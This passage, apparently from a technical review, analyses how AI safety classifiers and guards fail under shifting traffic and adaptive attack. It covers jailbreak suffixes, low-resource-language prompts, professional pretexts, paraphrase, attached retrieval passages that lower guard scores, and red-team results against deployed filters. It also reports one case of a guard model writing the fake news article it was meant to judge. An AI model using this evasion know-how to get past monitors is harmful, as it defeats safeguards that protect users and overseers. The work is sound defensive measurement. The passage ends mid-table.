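| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false positive rate above about 9%, and most of the results are higher than that. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. These thresholds gave a lower false positive rate than the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

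For MTK and the probe, this is partly because their harmless reference prompts also include Dolly prompts. These detectors therefore give other Dolly prompts especially low scores, which leads to a threshold that is too low for other prompts. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations. CARE's thresholds, which had some margin, also mostly held when the dataset changed.

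### Detection after a reset

Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold again on real users' prompts, which returned MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the higher threshold also caught fewer attacks. Across twelve families of published jailbreaks, including role-play templates, persuasive rewordings and translations into Zulu, the probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The high detection rates before the reset had depended on blocking far more harmless prompts than the operator intended.

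Some families have much larger gaps than the average. One of them, SAA, combines a fixed template with a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family but detected only 11.4% of the prompts at the reset threshold. On Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the detection rate was 0.2%.

The SAA scores on Llama 2 were bunched just below the threshold, so the filter detected only 11.4% of the SAA prompts, at a false positive rate of 5.4%. If the scores had followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as in the running example, the same AUROC of 0.942 would have meant detecting about 72% at a false positive rate of 5%. In the actual test, a slightly lower threshold would have detected every SAA prompt and raised the false positive rate to 7.6%, which is 11 more false positives among the 500 harmless prompts. Whether a filter catches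 a whole family of attacks can therefore depend on which harmless prompts happen to be in the data used to set the threshold.

The original SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also attached the strings to 850 different harmful requests. On Llama 2, MTK detected 11.2% of these requests with the strings attached and 93.5% without them.

When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, which is more realistic for a busy service, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any of the four models. The attack prompts were publicly available, and the simulated attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors. However, a detection here means recognising an attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have produced anything harmful. The chat models are also old, and some of the detectors were adapted from the originals, so the exact rates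 may not carry over to current systems.

### New kinds of harmful prompt

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts used a professional pretext, such as a security test, a thesis or a competitor analysis. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Young concluded that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise, and ranked them by how much accuracy they lost on the new prompts.

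But accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which differed greatly between the two groups. The totals imply that the public prompts included 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new prompts included 135 harmful and 10 harmless.

Young did not publish separate detection rates for the public and new harmful prompts, but his other figures are enough to estimate them. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It correctly classified 49 of the 145 new prompts, which included 10 harmless ones. If it was as accurate on those 10 as on harmless prompts in general, about 9 of the 49 were harmless and 40 were harmful. It therefore detected about 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 30%, and about 727 of the 800 public ones, or 91%. The same calculation for other guards gives the last two columns of the table.

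| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The top three guards detected a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new group. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy also halved, but its detection rate hardly changed. If its error rates had been the same on both groups, its accuracy on the new prompts would still have been only about 27%, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Its detection rate was stable but poor, since it missed about four in five harmful prompts in both groups. Qwen3Guard-8B's detection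 rate fell sharply, but it still detected more of the new harmful prompts than LlamaGuard-3-8B did.

The new prompts are a small sample, and Young puts the margin of error for accuracy on them at about 8 percentage points. He wrote them for the study and acknowledges that they may favour the styles of attack he expected to succeed. The guards did worst on prompts with a corporate pretext, of which the best guard detected only 25%.

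Some of the loss may come from a difference between the guard's policy and the one used to label the prompts. One prompt in the new group asks a shop for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died, and another asks how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. A shop assistant should perhaps refuse the refund, but many safety policies would allow both messages, and a guard that follows such a policy would be marked wrong for allowing them.

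Young also found that monitors sometimes answer the prompt like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict, a failure that the usual error rates don't describe. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, the prompt requested a sample fake news article and the monitor wrote it. An operator has to decide in advance whether a prompt passes when the monitor gives no verdict.

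### Rewording

Even rewording a reply without changing its meaning can move its score across the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on replies from a language model. Their scores reverse the scale used so far, so 1 means safe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would pass the first refusal and block the second.

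One study used a language model to paraphrase replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and checked whether any paraphrase of a reply changed a guard's verdict. It tested six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. The verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently called safe. Depending on the guard, it changed for 24% to 83% of replies with scores in the middle and 36% to 75% of those confidently called unsafe. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to cause more misses than false alarms.

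The last range is uncertain. Several of the rates are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that they were calculated from few confidently unsafe replies. The chance that at least one paraphrase changes the verdict also rises with the number of paraphrases.

Some of the paraphrases probably also changed the meaning. One of Pinneri and Louizos's examples replaces "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different and more innocent instruction. They used the same small language model to write and check the paraphrases. When they tested this checker on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their own standard for similar meaning. A stricter confidence cutoff made the checker more reliable, but it then rejected most of the good paraphrases too.

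Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. For the larger Granite Guardian, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For safe replies rewritten in those styles, this guard's rate of changed verdicts rose from 18.9% to 26.9% after the training.

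The operator's instructions can have a similar effect. Young ran five guards with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who rewrites the template therefore has to test the filter again, even if the traffic is the same.

### Other languages

A new language can change both the harmless and the harmful traffic. The *HaloGuard 1.0* report warns that a guard can do well in English but much worse in other languages because its developers never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe there. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, found that every family of guards did best in English.

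Comparisons between languages often use F1, which depends on the share of harmful items as well as on the error rates. Lenin and colleagues collected F1 figures for two sets of replies with almost the same share of harmful items, 16.7% in the English WildGuardTest and 16.6% in PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. WildGuard's F1 is 75.4% on the English set and 63.5% on the multilingual one. Llama Guard 4 falls from 66.4% to 53.4%. Qwen3Guard-8B, whose training data cover 119 languages, falls only from 78.9% to 77.6%. The shares are too similar to explain these differences, but the conversations may also differ in difficulty.

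Multilingual guards may still perform worse than their figures suggest on what people write in their own languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind these guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Translation carries over the harms that English speakers thought to include, but not local slang or slurs.

A monitor held to a low false positive rate can miss most jailbreaks in less common languages. In experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues, after the threshold was reset to the 5% false positive target, MTK detected 75.2% of the Zulu jailbreaks on Llama 3 but only 3.4% on Llama 2. This failure was not visible in MTK's AUROC for the Zulu prompts on Llama 2, which was 0.902.

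### Added documents

Many applications look up documents and attach them to the user's question before sending it to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless documents affect a guard's verdict on the question. They gave three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models 6,795 harmful queries, each with and without five Wikipedia passages attached.

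On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the queries. Most of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, on 24% of the queries. A single passage caused much of the effect, and passages chosen at random also caused it. When the guards judged replies instead of queries, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases.

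On 1,569 harmless queries, adding the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. She et al. suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safety, so attaching an article makes any query look safer.

In the running example, this would be like lowering every score by 0.5. The false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.24%, and the detection rate from 37% to 20%. An operator who tracked only false positives would think the filter had improved. If the harmless and harmful scores really had moved together, lowering the threshold by 0.5 would restore both original rates.

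Telling the guards to ignore any attached documents reduced the number of changed verdicts on queries for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered the rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies.

### Resetting the threshold on live traffic

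The simplest response to a shift in traffic is to collect recent exchanges, score them and reset the threshold with the quantile rule. This usually needs very little labelling. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful exchange, which hardly affects a threshold set at the 100th highest score. The quantile rule then gives the same kind of guarantee as before, as long as harmless traffic resembles the new sample.

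Resetting the threshold restores the old false positive rate but not the old detection rate. Suppose harmless scores have risen by 0.5 and harmful scores have stayed where they were. Moving the threshold from 2.326 to 2.826 brings the false positive rate back from 3.4% to 1%, but the detection rate falls from 37% to 20%. No threshold can restore both rates, because the two groups of scores now overlap more.

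Setting the threshold from unlabelled samples is risky when the false positive budget is small and harmful traffic surges. Suppose an operator with a budget of 0.1% resets the threshold during a week in which 1% of all traffic is harmful. Many of the highest scores belong to harmful items, so a threshold that blocks the top 0.1% of the sample would be at about 3.45 instead of 3.09, and the detection rate would fall from 14% to about 7%. Someone therefore needs to review the highest-scoring items and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

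### Reweighting old data

When only the mix of topics has changed, the operator may be able to reuse old data. Reweighted conformal methods weight each old item by how common such items are in the new traffic relative to the old, then apply the quantile rule to the weighted scores.

Suppose coding requests were 20% of the harmless data used to set the threshold and are now 60% of harmless traffic. At the current threshold, the filter blocks 3% of coding requests and 0.5% of the rest, so the false positive rate has risen from 1% (0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5%) to 2% (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5%). To correct for the change, the operator gives each coding request in the old data a weight of 3 and every other request a weight of 0.5, then raises the threshold until the weighted share of blocked requests is back at 1%. The formal rule also includes the new item's weight and assumes that item has the worst possible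 score, just as conformal risk control adds 1 for the unseen loss.

The guarantee requires correct weights and coding requests that have the same distribution of scores as before. It also fails for kinds of text absent from the old data, because no weight can make up for having no examples. Uneven weights also reduce the effective amount of data, so in this example 1,000 old items give about as much information as 500 unweighted ones.

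The same method could in principle correct the miss rate, but the operator would need to know how the mix of harmful requests had changed. That requires a representative sample of new harmful requests, and the original problem was that the operator didn't have one.

### Retraining the filter

A better threshold can't help when the scoring model no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, so operators also retrain the model. To study how quickly retraining becomes necessary, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023 in *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

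They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own verdicts as the labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. The method works when jailbreaks change slowly, because the detector still classifies most of each week's new prompts correctly and can learn the new details from them. If a completely new technique appears, the detector labels those prompts harmless and is then trained on the wrong labels.

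These data change slowly in part because of how Piet and colleagues built them. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation that drew repeatedly from 76 prompts on one website, according to how many votes each had at the time. Piet and colleagues also assume that nobody adapts their prompts to the detector.

Updating a filter to catch one kind of attack can make it worse at detecting others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-style ones and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA itself from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. The operator therefore has to measure detection of every kind of harm again after each update.

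Standard training methods don't prevent the problem either. The drop Fomin measured on datasets left out of training appeared with all four main language models tested (2 to 27 billion parameters). Reweighting the training examples, balancing the classes and training the probe to ignore which dataset an example came from all failed to close the gap.

### Why misses are harder to re-measure

The operator therefore has much better information about false positives than about misses. In a million exchanges, the filter in the running example blocks 10,036 items, 37 of them harmful. If harmless scores rise by 0.5, the number of blocks more than triples, and wrongly blocked users complain. If the average harmful score falls from 2 to 1, the number of blocks drops only from 10,036 to 10,008. Detection has then fallen from 37% to 9%, but the count typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the operator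 could not see the fall in the totals.

Reviewing the blocked items doesn't solve this, because the missed items are among those that passed. A sample of 30 harmful exchanges would be enough to notice such a large drop, since the filter would catch about 3 of them instead of 11. But finding 30 in random traffic would mean reading about 300,000 exchanges, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. Reading only the items that score just below the threshold takes less time, but it misses harmful text that scores far below it.

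Operators can instead write new harmful prompts or collect them from forums, as Young and Piet and colleagues did. But the miss rate on those prompts may be very different from the miss rate on the harmful prompts users are now sending.

Piet and colleagues propose a way to find some new jailbreaks automatically. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, their system replaces the harmful request with ten others, each for a different kind of harm. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the rest of the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. The system found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed, including strings of characters produced by an optimisation program. It depends on another filter, OpenAI's moderation service, to recognise the first harmful reply, and it can't find a harmful request that works only once. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed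 4.1% of successful jailbreaks in the main dataset, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to label training data.

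## How well does a filter hold when people try to get past it?

An adaptive attacker changes inputs in response to the filter, whereas most of the traffic changes described so far had nothing to do with it. The attacker can tell whether a wording worked by whether the request is blocked or answered.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports classifier recall at the top of the scale on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, but it also says the company does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. Both can be true because recall is an average over a fixed test set, while an attacker needs to find only one request that the classifiers miss.

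### Average and worst-case miss rates

A miss rate measured on a test set predicts how many harmful items will pass in use only if those items come from the same source as the test set. The guarantees for a fixed threshold also assume this. But an attacker who finds a wording that passes will use it again. An input filter that doesn't change gives the same text the same score every time, so the miss rate for that attacker is 100%. If a filter missed 1% of harmful items on the test set, and one harmful item in ten in use reused such a wording while the rest resembled the test set, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

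The worst-case miss rate is the highest rate an attacker can reach by choosing what to send. If one useful text passes and the attacker can find and resend it, the worst case is 100%, whatever the average miss rate. Two filters with the same average can differ greatly in how hard their misses are to find. One might miss 1% of harmful items in no obvious pattern, while another misses every item of one recognisable kind that makes up 1% of the test set. The second is much easier to exploit once somebody notices the pattern.

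The false positive rate is less vulnerable to attack than the false negative rate, because harmless users don't look for inputs that the filter misclassifies. However, attackers can also trigger false blocks on purpose to keep other people from using a service.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing the filter, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the miss rate were cut to 0.1%, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which is a small obstacle if a program is sending the prompts.

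Lowering the threshold makes it harder to get past the filter through repeated attempts, but it also blocks more harmless items. The hypothetical filter from the earlier sections has to block 63% of harmless items to miss only 1% of harmful ones. If someone makes 100 independent attempts, the filter can miss only 0.01% of harmful items to keep the chance of any getting through at 1%. That requires a threshold of about −1.72, which blocks 96% of harmless items.

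Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Sending an identical prompt 100 times to an unchanging input filter gives the same result every time, so the chance of success stays at 1%. Attackers also want different things, some of which the filter detects more reliably. Suppose half of them have no chance at all and the other half have a 2% chance per attempt. The average is still 1%, but only 43% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts, instead of 63%. If the average stays the same, differences in attackers' chances per attempt always lower the share who ever succeed.

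An attacker who learns from failed attempts is likely to get past a filter sooner. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The attacker then has a better than even chance of success within 37 attempts, compared with 693 without learning. Attackers can also share what they find, so that one person's success gives everyone else a wording that passes on the first try.

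OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages over a set of requests. Some developers now also report results over several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a stricter measure, in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Both tests measure the model's own refusals, but the second would suit a filter equally well.

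The same system card gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its test used 1,810 selected attacks, which planted instructions meant to redirect a model while it was doing a task. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Astra's 8.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. If instead attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others, the rate per attempt would be 8.5%. So the result for 15 attempts doesn't determine the chance of success in one attempt or in 1,000.

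### Bans and rate limits

An operator can also act against accounts, for example by banning each one after its third blocked prompt. An attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt then has only a 3% chance of getting something through before the ban. With 33 accounts, the same attacker gets 99 attempts and is back to a 63% chance. How much the ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

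A rate limit also gives the operator more time to notice the pattern of blocks and retrain the filter. If each account can send only ten prompts a day, 100 attempts from one account take ten days. But a ban triggered only by blocks doesn't stop somebody who already has a wording that passes.

Bans also make false positives more harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user with 300 exchanges has a 58% chance of being blocked at least three times, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 0.4%. In practice the errors cluster, so a security researcher might reach the third block within an hour.

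When an account reaches a set level of risk in OpenAI's monitoring, the company has several options short of a ban. It may review the account, monitor it more closely, move it to a stricter configuration, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or suspend it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may catch people doing defensive work.

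### Effort as a measure of robustness

Attackers choose their inputs, so no single miss rate describes what they will achieve. An evaluator can instead measure how much work a particular group of attackers, with particular tools and access, needs to find a failure. Organised attacks of this kind, made with the developer's consent, are called red-teaming. Red-teamers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on nearly all the forbidden requests in a field, because someone attempting a long and difficult project needs many answers.

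The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

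In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team attributes models' improved resistance to jailbreaks to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers around the model, rather than to the models' greater capability. The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but much less time for other kinds of harm. An operator therefore can't infer from the biology result how well a filter resists requests about explosives.

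The time to a first failure also depends heavily on luck. Suppose that testers find jailbreaks at random moments but at a constant average rate, and that they test two equally robust models until each fails once. In about 5% of such comparisons, one model would last at least 40 times as long as the other. Skilled testers' discovery times probably vary less than this, and the 40-fold figure may rest on more than one discovery per model. Smaller differences between single discovery times are much weaker evidence that one model is more robust.

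### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented tests are of a family of filters at Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter for prompts and another for replies, using examples that a language model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a single approach that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

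The 3,000 hours are evidence about the prototype, which refused many more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues relied on automated tests for a version meant for practical use. In those tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. This version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

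### Constitutional Classifiers++

Later tests at Anthropic uncovered weaknesses in this design, in which one filter checks only the prompt and the other only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with what they call an exchange classifier, the filter described earlier that checks each part of the reply together with the prompt. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. This way, neither could look more robust merely because it blocked more.

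Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure (a "high-risk vulnerability") when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail score of an unguarded model. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 attacks on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

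The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older filters. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing scores every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. Red-teamers found 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries.

The final system replaces the lightweight first classifier with a linear probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the second classifier's log-odds and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, log-odds of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier give 0.65. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight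 questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Refusals, production traffic | Extra computing (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

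The final system's 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The figure includes any correct blocks, so the filter would block at most 0.050% of that traffic by mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when they gave the older design a new threshold, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore doesn't depend on the final architecture, which also refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate systems. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

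The study also reports an average success rate. Roughly 1.4% of attempts in about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges succeeded against a probe working alone. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one serious failure in 198,000 queries, because it counts single harmful answers, while a serious failure requires one attack that works on at least six questions. The people who made the recorded attempts were also not responding to that probe, so the 1.4% doesn't show how often they would have succeeded after practicing against it.

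### How much the failure counts can settle

The older design had about 2.1 times as many serious failures per query as the exchange classifier, but with only 15 failures in total, this could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or about 25%, and had 2 of the 15 failures. If both designs were equally robust, it would have had 2 or fewer about one time in four. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the older design's failure rate to the exchange classifier's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data don't show which design is harder to break.

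The comparison between the oldest and the final system, 13 failures against 1, is not conclusive either. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems all judge the reply together with the prompt, so their results can be combined, and this gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, the chance of so few failures would be about 4.5%. Reading the whole exchange probably helps, but how much is very uncertain.

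These calculations treat every query as a separate trial, but red-teaming queries are often related. A tester may use 10,000 queries to refine one idea, or turn one discovery into several similar failures, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The main model also differed in some of the tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before testing the first cascade. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the main model mattered little in the first comparison, because earlier work had found that the robustness of a guarded system depends mostly on its classifiers.

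The testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system, but this evidence is limited in the same way. If they would find one at a constant average rate, 1,736 hours without success imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes them more than about 580 hours on average. A hundred equally skilled people could do 580 hours of work in a day. The calculation also doesn't apply to people with more skill, better tools or a different approach.

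Participants in Anthropic's reward programme sent the first cascade 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as the final system faced, and nobody found one attack that got it to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So a larger test than the one the final system passed missed failures that other people could find.

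Anthropic also ran the study on its own product. Everyone credited on the paper worked there, and the company designed the programme, chose the questions and defined what counted as a serious failure. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the outside experts' success, even though that success weakens its claim for the first cascade. Independent testing would still be more convincing, especially for the final system, whose result is based on one failure.

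### Tests of deployed models in 2026

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check how well the final system held because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

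The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours to break, probably in the same test. In another test, an AI system that the newspaper agreed not to name refused a dangerous request, but complied after the UK AI Security Institute's team sent it thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools make hours of human effort a less stable measure, because a filter that took an expert a week to break may take the next person only as long as running a program.

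The UK AI Security Institute also works with developers before problems become public. It reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

The developers' own reports are more favourable. Anthropic hired outside companies to attack the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

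According to Anthropic, most of the help that Fable 5.1 gave in these sessions was of a kind its policy allows. If so, the filter classified those exchanges correctly, and a better scoring model under the same policy would have passed them too. They would not count toward an average or worst-case miss rate, which covers only exchanges that the policy forbids.

Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the harmful questions were a random sample, that result would put the attacker's success rate on such questions below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

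Anthropic sums up these results by saying it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That category is narrow because a jailbreak must be serious on all four of Anthropic's criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic says the same about Fable 5, even though the technique that Amazon's researchers found led to that model's suspension for more than two weeks.

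The test results don't show whether Fable 5.1 is more robust than GPT-5.5, even though testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1 in 74 hours and found one in GPT-5.5 after six. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 74 hours without one shows only that the average time to find one is more than about 25 hours. A single discovery after six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from less than 2 hours to more than 200. The testers, tasks and access also differed between the two systems.

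OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like GPT-6 Astra, and it aims to make them hard to find. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see where in the system an attempt had been blocked, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get past the policy and leave the model able to do the task well.

OpenAI's internal searches found additional jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, counting only the model under attack. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks that search found, so readers can't calculate how much computing it took to find each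 one, the figure an attacker or an operator would most want to know.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. The miss rate fell from about 34% to 17%, but the false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%, so at least part of the improvement may come from a stricter boundary rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Some of the remaining misses may also be requests that OpenAI's policy allows and SecureBio's doesn't. The test used a set of requests rather than a persistent attacker, so operators can't tell from the 17% miss rate how long the safeguards would hold against one.

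## Can any filter be proved to hold against every attempt?

A filter that blocks everything holds against every attempt, so a proof is useful only for a filter that lets most harmless items through. Red-teaming can't provide such a proof because it covers only the attacks that people tried. The available proofs cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only those that change an item by no more than a set amount.

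Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It shows that, for a harmful item the filter blocks, no change within a stated limit, such as adding up to 20 tokens at the end, brings the item's score below the threshold. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes, other kinds of change, or harmful items that the filter already misses.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, 2023) developed a simple certificate that works with almost any filter. They were responding to programs that search for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that can be added to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. In one of their tests, 12-token strings cut a small guard's detection rate from 100% to zero.

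The erase-and-check method removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of *d*. It scores the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if any score reaches the threshold. The table shows an invented example with a threshold of 2 and a maximum of four erased tokens, counting each word as one token. The attacker has added three words to a request for a fraudulent email.

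| Words erased | Text scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
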